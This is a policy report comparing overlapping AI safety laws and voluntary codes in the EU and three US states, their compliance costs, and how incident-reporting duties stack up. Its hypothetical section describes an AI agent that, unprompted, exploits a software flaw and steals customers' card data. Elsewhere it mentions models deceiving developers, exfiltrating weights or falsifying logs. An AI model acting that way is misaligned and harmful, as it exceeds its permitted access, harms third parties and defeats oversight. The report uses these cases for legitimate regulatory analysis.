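# Overlapping AI safety rules and cumulative compliance burden

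## The layers of AI safety rules and the ways they overlap

AI safety rules are the laws, technical standards and public commitments that governments and companies use to try to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. These rules have multiplied since 2023, and many organisations that build or use AI are now subject to several at once. The cumulative burden on an organisation is the total cost of all the rules that bind it, including costs that arise only because the rules interact, such as paying a lawyer to work out which of two definitions applies. In July 2026 the European Union rewrote parts of its main AI law, partly to lower that burden. Whether such consolidation makes AI safer or mainly reduces paperwork depends on which rules overlap, how they overlap, and what kind of work organisations no longer have to do once the overlap is removed.

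### Three layers of rules

General AI laws apply across industries. The broadest is the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, which scales its duties to risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's summary page, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring, CV-sorting software and robot-assisted surgery as examples. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The United States has no federal counterpart, so some states have passed their own laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. All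 three laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and mainly require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Law firms disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork" and note that Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. The evidence on definitions favours the second view. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same words to set the casualty threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at death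 or serious injury to more than 50 people. The audit requirement is a real difference between the laws, and complying with it will probably be expensive.

Much of this layer does not apply yet. The EU dates below come from the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Law | What applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
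| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Transparency duties, with a short grace period for some older systems | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Whole act, in the main | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Whole act | 1 January 2027 |
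| Illinois act | State disclosures and whistleblower protection | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois act | Safety frameworks and audits | 1 January 2028 |

As of December 2026, the EU's high-risk duties and two of the three state laws have been adopted but do not yet apply, so any figure for their cost is a forecast.

Sector rules are mostly older, and they apply to AI because it has entered products or activities that were already regulated. The EU's medical device regulations cover diagnostic software, and its Machinery Regulation covers factory robots, whether or not they use AI. Banking supervisors examine how banks make loan decisions, including the models they use. Data protection and cybersecurity law apply across industries, but they also belong in this layer because each deals with one concern and covers AI incidentally. The main EU examples are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),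 which governs personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements.

Voluntary commitments make up the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a safety framework in 2023 that sets out which severe risks the company tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Other developers followed. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's AI work, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, is a free guide to finding and handling AI risks. Most recently, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026. According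 to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order invites developers to give federal agencies access to certain models 30 days before release and expressly creates no licensing requirement.

Voluntary standards and codes differ in their legal effect. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard officially recognised by the EU, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the AI Act. Signatories to the Code of Practice get no such presumption, though they may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. This difference matters more than it should because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards that the Commission requested for high-risk AI, on quality management. According to the European Parliament's researchers, the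 Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

Commitments can also become law. New York's legislators wrote in the RAISE Act that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers. They made the frameworks compulsory for large developers because not every company was disclosing enough.

### Which rules bind whom

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, cite datasets of more than 200 US state and federal AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. They conclude that firms are unsure which to follow. That is plausible, but the totals are a poor measure of burden because only a fraction of these laws and standards apply to any one organisation. An organisation's burden depends on the combination that applies to it.

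Frontier developers face the most layers of rules. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based; Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments did not change this scope. A developer that also sells a chatbot built on its own model has further duties as the provider of an AI system. The three state laws add to these requirements. New York's RAISE Act applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and most of its duties fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer also has its own safety framework, the Code of Practice if it signed, and the federal request for early access to consider. The RAISE Act describes its duties as "cumulative" with those under other law, so complying with another statute does not by itself satisfy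 them.

A company that sells hospitals software for finding tumours in scans has to satisfy the EU medical device rules, which for most such software require a conformity assessment, a check before sale, by an approved outside body. Software that needs this outside check generally also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and those duties start in August 2028. The GDPR governs the patient data. The American frontier laws do not apply, even if the product runs on another company's frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York.

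A small firm that drafts its letters with a bought-in chatbot has much less to do. The AI Act requires it, like every provider and deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work), to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, softened this duty so that no firm has to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. If customers' details go into the chatbot, the GDPR applies. The chatbot's supplier must let people know that they are talking to a machine, and the law firm Cobalt (2026) stresses that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the delays elsewhere. If the small firm starts using the chatbot to rank job applicants, that use is high-risk, and from December 2027 the firm may take on the supplier's duties along with the user's.

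The overlap therefore differs by company. A frontier developer faces similar demands from several governments, while the maker of scan-reading software faces two laws from the same legislature. The small firm is more likely to pay for advice on whether a rule applies to it at all.

### Duplication, divergence, conflict and gaps

Duplication means that two rules require the same thing, so an organisation does or reports the same work twice. Under the AI Act, public bodies and some private organisations, such as lenders that use AI to score credit, must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for risky uses of personal data. Both assessments cover who is affected, what could go wrong and which safeguards exist. The amended Article 27 of the AI Act, set out in the Future of Life Institute's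 edition of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now lets an organisation copy parts of its data protection assessment into its fundamental rights assessment or cross-refer to them.

Rules diverge when they pursue the same aim with different definitions, deadlines or formats. The EU and New York, for example, both use training compute to identify the models that need the closest attention. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and New York sets its threshold ten times higher. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train therefore falls under the EU's strictest rules for models but outside New York's law. Its developer has to track its obligations in each jurisdiction separately.

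Two rules conflict when nobody can obey both, and EU law came close to this over bias. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but finding out whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group may require data on ethnicity, which the GDPR generally forbids anyone to process. Legislators avoided the conflict by creating an exception under strict safeguards, and in July 2026 they extended it to makers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, describe a "human oversight paradox", in which requirements for human control are hard to reconcile with systems designed to act alone. This difficulty is real, but it is between a rule and a technology, so merging rules would not remove it.

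Removing an overlap can open a gap, meaning a risk that no rule covers. The AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply directly to AI in industrial machinery, on top of the Machinery Regulation. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery to sector law instead, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into that law in time for August 2028. EU legislators set that date expressly to avoid a "legal gap". If the Commission is late, an AI component that stops a press when a hand enters it would still be subject to the general machinery rules but not to any equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

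Overlap also affects penalties. Kyrychenko and colleagues reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from Europe, the United States and Asia and found that one AI decision can breach several laws at once, so that penalties accumulate. Overlapping laws can therefore increase a company's legal exposure even when they don't add to its daily work. The preamble to the amending regulation calls on EU and national authorities to take account of final fines already imposed for the same conduct.

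### Administrative and substantive costs

Administrative cost is the cost of producing and filing information for an authority, while substantive compliance cost is the cost of changing what the organisation does. New York's act imposes both. A large developer has to file a renewed disclosure statement every two years and normally send the state, every three months, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must also carry out the assessments its framework promises and follow its own plan for protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), which takes engineers, computing time and security staff.

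A shared form or portal reduces administrative cost but not substantive cost. New York already does this in a modest way by letting a developer put the required information in a larger document, such as the system card that companies publish with a new model. One publication can then serve several laws, but the testing behind it costs the same. Exempting a product from a requirement reduces both costs, and whether that makes anyone less safe depends on how dangerous the exempted products were. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did some of each. They gave smaller companies a simplified documentation template and narrowed the definition of the safety components that bring a product into the high-risk class.

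The cost of reporting safety work and the cost of doing it are not fully separate. A developer cannot summarise a risk assessment it never made, so a duty to report can force it to do the assessment. Cutting a report because it is "only paperwork" may therefore remove the reason somebody ran the test. Any estimate that combines the two costs, as burden figures sometimes do, hides this effect.

### Two outcomes to measure

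Consolidation could succeed by reducing paperwork or by making harms fewer or smaller, and each needs its own evidence. Paperwork can be measured in hours, filings, fees and compliance staff, and harms in deaths, injuries, financial losses and violations of people's rights.

Suppose merging two regimes saves a company 1,000 hours a year. The effect on safety depends on how staff used those hours before and how they use them now. If they had been copying results from one form to another, safety stays the same. If they had been running a test that only one regime required, safety may fall. If the company moves the hours from forms to testing, safety may improve.

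Harm is also much harder to count, especially at the severe end. New York's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If such an event had a 2% chance of happening each year and better rules halved that chance, it would take centuries to detect the improvement. Smaller incidents provide more data, but they are known largely through reports, so a reform that cuts reporting can lower the count while the harms continue.

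The European debate conflates compliance costs with protection. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that businesses find the EU's simplification drive too slow and too complicated, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. These complaints are compatible, because the first concerns cost and the second protection. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels has mainly bought time. The amending regulation's preamble promises lighter compliance without any loss of protection, but nobody can test this yet because the high-risk duties it concerns have not begun to apply. Much of the usable evidence on harm comes from nuclear power, health care and construction, which have long rulebooks and long accident records.

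## What frontier developers must do under four sets of rules

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice all govern how companies manage the severe risks of their most capable models. The three state laws are similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's first version in December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, which closely tracks California's text, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Illinois legislators then reused most of that wording. The Code has its own definitions and its own regulator, so it is harder to combine with the state laws.

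### Which developers the rules cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the American pattern with two thresholds, which also appear in the Illinois statute and in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a model that will use more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer, the category with most of the duties.

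The EU has no revenue test. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff from the evaluation group METR, explains that the AI Act's safety duties apply from 10^25 operations upwards unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, but Meta did not. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's safety duties. It has to prove compliance in some other way, such as by comparing its measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

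In all three states, a start-up with revenue of $50 million and a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train must publish a short report at release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It needs no safety framework or audit. The civil-penalty sections of all three laws apply only to large developers, so its duties carry no civil penalty. In the EU, the same start-up would have the full set of safety duties.

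The lower European threshold also covers more models. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the think tank CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch can list only models whose training compute it can estimate, so the true numbers are probably higher.

### The duties compared

The last column of the table gives a judgment on whether a large developer can do the work once for all the regimes that require it.

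| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code | Do it once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Ten topics | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten, from 2028 | Adds manipulation and a security goal | Yes, if written to the strictest text |
| Risk assessment | Developer chooses the method | Same | Same | Conditions for evaluators; outside evaluators for most new models | Yes, if run to the Code's conditions |
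| Report at release | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries | To the AI Office | Adapt |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months | No matching filing | One text, three filings |
| Outside audit of compliance | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | No | Separate |
| Ownership statement and fee | No | Every two years | Every year | No | Separate |
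| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in the act | Yes | Yes | Adapt |
| Highest penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of turnover or €15m, under the AI Act | Penalties add up |

**Safety framework.** California, Illinois and New York require safety frameworks to cover the same topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Kodama and Chen conclude that New York's frameworks must be fuller. A developer whose framework meets New York's requirement should therefore satisfy all three states.

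A document written to satisfy the state laws needs additions to meet the Code, which can go in the same document. The Code covers harmful manipulation, which no state law mentions. The states count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The Code lists cyber offence without that limit, so in Europe developers must also assess the risk that a model helps human hackers. Signatories must also set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to keep out. These must include at least outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders, including a model copying out its own weights.

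**Risk assessment.** The state laws let developers choose their testing methods, but developers must describe their tests, run them as described and summarise the results. Under the Code, where the risk calls for it, testers should get versions of the model with minimal guardrails, internal documentation, enough computing power and staff, and a recommended minimum of twenty business days to test before release. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators for a new model. CSIS notes that this does not apply if the model is about as safe as an existing one or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

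A developer that tests under the Code's conditions can summarise the results for every state, so it needs to pay for testing, probably the most expensive item on the list, only once. Tests designed only for the state laws might leave out manipulation and might not involve outsiders, so they would not be enough for Europe.

**Report at release.** Every frontier developer in the three states must publish seven basic facts about a new model, such as its languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps taken under the framework. All three states accept a system card that contains this information. Only Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, a small job that a developer can do once and reuse.

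Under the Code, a signatory writes a report on the model for the AI Office before placing the model on the market. As a regulator, the AI Office can see details that a public version leaves out. The states let companies redact trade secrets and security details from public documents if they give a reason and keep the full text for five years. Realistically, a company therefore needs at least two documents based on the same results.

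The framework duty in Illinois starts on 1 January 2028, but the text does not delay the release report, which therefore applies from 1 January 2027. For a year, large developers in Illinois will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require, so in practice they will use the one they wrote for California.

**Internal use.** Companies often use a new model in their own work before they release it, and California, New York and Illinois require quarterly summaries of what could go wrong. The three states' requirements are worded almost identically, so a developer can send the same text to California's Office of Emergency Services, an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. A developer may choose a different reasonable schedule in California, but needs the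 state's agreement in New York and Illinois.

**Outside audit.** Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the yearly audit covers a large developer's compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, release reports and quarterly summaries. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and examines the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

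A European outside evaluator tests what the model can do, while an Illinois auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would. Neither can replace the other, though an evaluator's results are useful evidence for an auditor. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a duty to use outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York's dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition from industry. Both states now require developers only to disclose how far outsiders were involved. California and New York may still benefit from the Illinois audit, because the framework topics are the same and the findings will be public.

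**Whistleblowers.** California and Illinois protect employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, send them monthly updates on any complaint and share complaints with directors every quarter. Code signatories promise not to retaliate against staff who report systemic risks and to tell workers about the policy each year. New York's act has no whistleblower section. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks this is probably because the state's general whistleblower law may already apply, while CSIS considers the omission a missed opportunity. A single channel and a yearly notice listing the right authority for each jurisdiction would cover everyone.

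**Ownership statements.** New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and three contact people. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5% or has done so in the past five years. Developers also pay a share of the regulator's costs. Failing to file carries a fine of $1,000 a day. These are purely administrative costs that involve no safety testing, but a regulator does need to know whom to call and who controls the company.

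**Penalties.** The maximum state penalties are small for companies of this size. If a developer with $5 billion in turnover skipped a test that its framework promised, each of the three states could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million in all. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines on model providers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so this developer could be fined up to $150 million. Europe's rules are therefore likely to drive compliance spending if the Commission uses its powers. Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement.

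### From company promises to law

Much of this similarity exists because legislators copied what companies were already doing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies (20, by CSIS's count) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess and reduce severe risks and to publish a safety framework, though nobody could fine them for failing to do so.

Companies followed through unevenly on their voluntary commitments. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. It also cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments in which the highest grade was Anthropic's B–. Such grades depend on the grader's criteria, but they support California legislators' stated reason for acting, which was that voluntary frameworks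 had left some companies' reporting inadequate. New York's legislators took their version of this finding almost word for word from California's SB 53.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, and makes breaking that framework a violation. If a company's framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and the company skips the test on one model, it now risks a penalty of up to $1 million. In 2024, it would only have broken a promise. The extra safety work therefore falls mostly on companies that weren't already keeping their promises.

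The state laws hold a developer to the framework it wrote but set no minimum level of safety. A developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break. Having to publish a justification discourages this, since journalists and researchers can compare the two versions, and so does the ban on materially misleading statements. But the incentive to make vague promises seems stronger, at least until a state brings its first case.

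Proposals that went well beyond industry practice failed. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS finds that the bills that became law are more modest and mirror what companies already do.

The same few people and companies also took part in several of these processes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU Code. Agreement among the regimes is therefore weak evidence that the shared measures work, and mainly shows which measures the participants could accept.

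### The voluntary federal layer

The federal government has added voluntary arrangements. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, it requests access to models 30 days before release. CSIS traces the order to the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April, after reports that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered a compulsory review but settled on a voluntary one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, also has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

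This scheme fits the Code's timetable fairly well. Twenty business days is four weeks, so federal testers and the Code's outside evaluators could work in the same month before release. The company would still have to negotiate access twice, and the EU would not automatically accept results given to a federal agency.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that companies face no legal penalty for departing from the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409, only damage to their reputation, and that outsiders may learn little about how a company applies a voluntary standard. The government can also impose binding restrictions. CSIS reports that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. Companies will probably consider that directive when deciding whether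 to grant early access.

In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading companies released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a path towards a self-regulation standard and mostly welcomes it. If legislators treat the Joint Commitment as they treated the Seoul commitments, its promises may become statutory duties within a few years.

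### Why similar laws still multiply filings

In *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, Hodan Omaar (2026) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that the similarity between California's and New York's laws has solved very little. Both states regulate the same firms for the same risks, but meeting one state's requirements does not satisfy the other's. New York adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, the ownership statement and the fee. Omaar calls the result a "compliance tax" that moves money from safety research to administration. Illinois signed its own law six months after the article appeared, adding a third set of filings.

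CSIS finds that the rules converge on four measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It finds that they differ in which companies, models, risks and harms they cover. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, identifies a slightly different core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The difference is probably partly because CSIS included voluntary frameworks, some of which have no incident reporting, while Bailey compared three enacted laws that all require it.

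Omaar and CSIS are describing different costs. Safety work overlaps, so a developer that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others. Filings do not overlap, because each office wants its own copy. If *s* is the safety work that a regime requires and *a* is its administrative work, then the burden of several regimes is roughly

total burden = largest *s* + sum of all *a*

The formula fails where two regimes require different work, as with the Illinois audit and the Code's outside evaluation. The costs of the audit and the evaluation add up even though both are substantive.

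Companies are likely to behave as the formula assumes. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier companies will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global firms did with the GDPR. They can hardly leave the three states, which lawmakers there estimate make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois.

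Omaar also argues that either California's rules are inadequate or New York's stricter additions are unnecessary. This assumes that legislators already know the correct rule, but they don't, and CSIS treats the states as laboratories whose results could inform a federal law. The argument about diverted research money is weaker still, because Omaar gives no figure for what the extra filings cost.

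The worry about fragmentation has better support. New York's act lets its new office consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so the laws could diverge without a new statute. Similar laws are also easy to confuse. CSIS says SB 53 takes effect in January 2027, but Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) correctly gives January 2026. Omaar says New York's act includes whistleblower protections, but it does not. If policy specialists make these mistakes, companies will pay lawyers to track the differences between the laws.

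### A count for one developer

The count assumes a privately held American company with revenue of $5 billion that has signed the Code and sells its models in Europe and all three states. It covers a year, 2028 or later, in which New York's ownership statement, required every two years, is due. During that year the company releases one new model, which is more capable than its last, has no serious incidents and files its internal-use summaries every three months. The count excludes fees and updates to earlier documents.

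| Duty | Items if each regime is handled alone | Items if the work is combined |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 4 | 1 |
| Risk assessment of the new model | 4 | 1 |
| Report at release | 4 | 2 |
| Internal-use summaries | 12 | 4 |
| Compliance audit | 1 | 1 |
| Ownership statements | 2 | 2 |
| Whistleblower channel and notice | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **30** | **12** |

Taking part in the federal access scheme would add one item to each total. Each of the four combined summaries still goes to three offices, which makes twelve submissions. A shared filing point for the states would remove eight of them.

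The items differ greatly in size. If adapting and filing a summary for each extra office takes half a working day, the eight repeat submissions would take four days a year. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access to each new model, and the company would need that testing for Europe even without the three state laws.

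## One incident, many reports

The yearly count for a frontier developer was based on a year in which nothing went wrong. After an incident, reporting rules also apply, and they cover other companies as well as the developer. A hypothetical incident shows how these rules fit together.

Suppose it is March 2028, when all the laws below apply, and the EU has not changed its current deadlines. A large American developer that signed the Code of Practice sells an AI agent in Europe and the United States. A travel firm installs the agent and tells it to reconcile a year of supplier invoices. One invoice is missing, and the agent searches for it. Without being told to, it exploits an unknown flaw in the server software of an online marketplace in the EU and copies a file with the names, addresses and card numbers of 40,000 customers.

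### The first eight days

The agent breaks into the marketplace's systems at 09:00 on Monday. At 15:00 the security staff notice, cut the connection and find that it has taken customer records. Two reporting periods start then. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, requires larger online marketplaces to send an early warning within 24 hours. The GDPR requires them to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

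By Tuesday at 15:00 the marketplace has sent its early warning to the national cyber response team. The warning can be very short, and mainly states whether the marketplace suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The marketplace also tells the maker of the server software about the flaw. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It is unclear whether an agent with an innocent owner counts as a malicious actor, but a careful company would report anyway.

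On Wednesday at 15:00 investigators trace the traffic to the travel firm's agent and phone its developer. The travel firm also needs a lawyer, because it now holds stolen records. At 21:00 the developer confirms from its logs that its model was responsible. Under the Code of Practice the developer has five days from learning of its model's involvement to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, so the report is due the following Monday.

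The marketplace must file two reports by 15:00 on Thursday, the fuller NIS2 notification and the GDPR notice. The GDPR notice covers the kind of breach, roughly how many people and records it affects, a contact person, the likely consequences and the measures taken. Stolen card numbers put people at high risk, so the marketplace must also write to its customers.

Within eight days, three companies have sent six reports: three from the marketplace, two from the software maker and one from the developer. The American frontier laws may not require any more, because they apply only to a "critical safety incident", which this probably isn't.

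The required reports depend on the victim. If the agent had broken into a bank, DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, would replace NIS2. A bank that classified the incident as major at 19:00 on Monday would have to tell its supervisor by 23:00. A maker of insulin pumps would report under the medical device rules only if the intrusion might have led to death or serious harm to health, so it would have to report altered dosing software but not leaked patient records alone.

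| Rules | Who reports to whom | Trigger | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Firm in a covered sector to response team or cyber authority | "Significant" incident | 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours, then a final report a month later |
| GDPR | Firm in control of the data to data protection authority | Breach likely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness | Updates; letters to people at high risk |
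| DORA | Bank to financial supervisor | "Major" incident | 4 hours from classification, at most 24 from awareness | Intermediate report, then a final one |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Product maker to response team and ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency | Exploited flaw, or severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours, then a final report |
| Medical device rules | Device maker to national device authority | Actual or possible death or serious harm to health | 2, 10 or 15 days, by severity | Investigation and corrections |
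| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to market surveillance authority | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, by harm | Investigation; authority acts within seven days |
| Code of Practice | Model developer to AI Office | Serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by harm | Every four weeks, then within 60 days of resolution |
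| California | Frontier developer to Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Amended report, if the developer wishes |
| New York | Frontier developer to office in Department of Financial Services | Same | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Same |
| Illinois | Frontier developer to emergency agency and attorney general | Same | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Depends on the agency |

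Article 73 would apply to the hypothetical incident only if the agent counted as high-risk, for instance because the travel firm also used it to rank job applicants. The article already removes one overlap for AI in medical devices. Under the AI Act, the maker reports only infringements of fundamental rights, and the device rules cover injuries and deaths.

### Same facts, different thresholds

Much of the required content is the same, so a developer can write one page and send it to four offices. Every authority asks what happened, when, and whom to call. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists four items for the reporting form: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California has the same list, and so does Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on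 Frontier AI*.

Deciding whether to send the page is harder. The three state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists them as tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody in the invented incident is hurt. Even if each stolen card cost $500, the loss would be $20 million, a fiftieth of the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The developer would have to report under the state laws only if, for example, the agent had falsified its own activity log and lawyers agreed that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The GDPR clearly requires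 a report on the same facts.

Reporting thresholds also differ among European laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the NIS2 threshold depends on factors such as the number of users affected and the length of the disruption, while DORA uses prescriptive criteria set out in technical standards, so a company needs a separate decision procedure for each law. The Commission has proposed raising the GDPR threshold from "risk" to "high risk" and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Authorities would then receive fewer reports of minor breaches, but the GDPR would still not be aligned with the other laws.

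The deadlines also start at different moments. In the invented incident, the marketplace's countdown begins on Monday afternoon and the developer's on Wednesday night, for the same event. In *Four clocks, one incident*, the privacy lawyer Georgia Chatzitheodorou points out that a data centre is often the first to learn of an intrusion, yet it has no duties under the product and patient-safety rules that bind its customers. Under the GDPR it must tell its customers about any breach, however small. New York's deadline starts when the developer knows enough for a reasonable belief, while California's starts when it "discovers" the incident. A developer that monitors its agents badly will discover fewer incidents, and discover them later, so a deadline based on discovery gives it no reason to improve its monitoring.

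California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records law, but both let officials share them. In California, the emergency office or the attorney general may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the text of the reporting section published by CounselStack. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general. NIS2 requires authorities to keep reports confidential, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. None of these rules keeps the invented incident quiet, because the marketplace has to write to its customers. A developer that expected a confidential exchange with regulators may first learn from the newspapers that the incident is public.

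### Why the first filing matters most

A company writes its first report when it knows least about the incident. On Tuesday the marketplace tells the response team that an unknown outsider attacked it, which is its best guess. By Thursday the GDPR notice describes an AI agent working for a travel firm. The following Monday the developer reports to the AI Office that the agent got in at 09:00, six hours before the marketplace noticed. Each account is reasonable given what was known at the time, but a regulator or a lawyer for the customers can compare the three and ask why the story changed and who knew what at each point.

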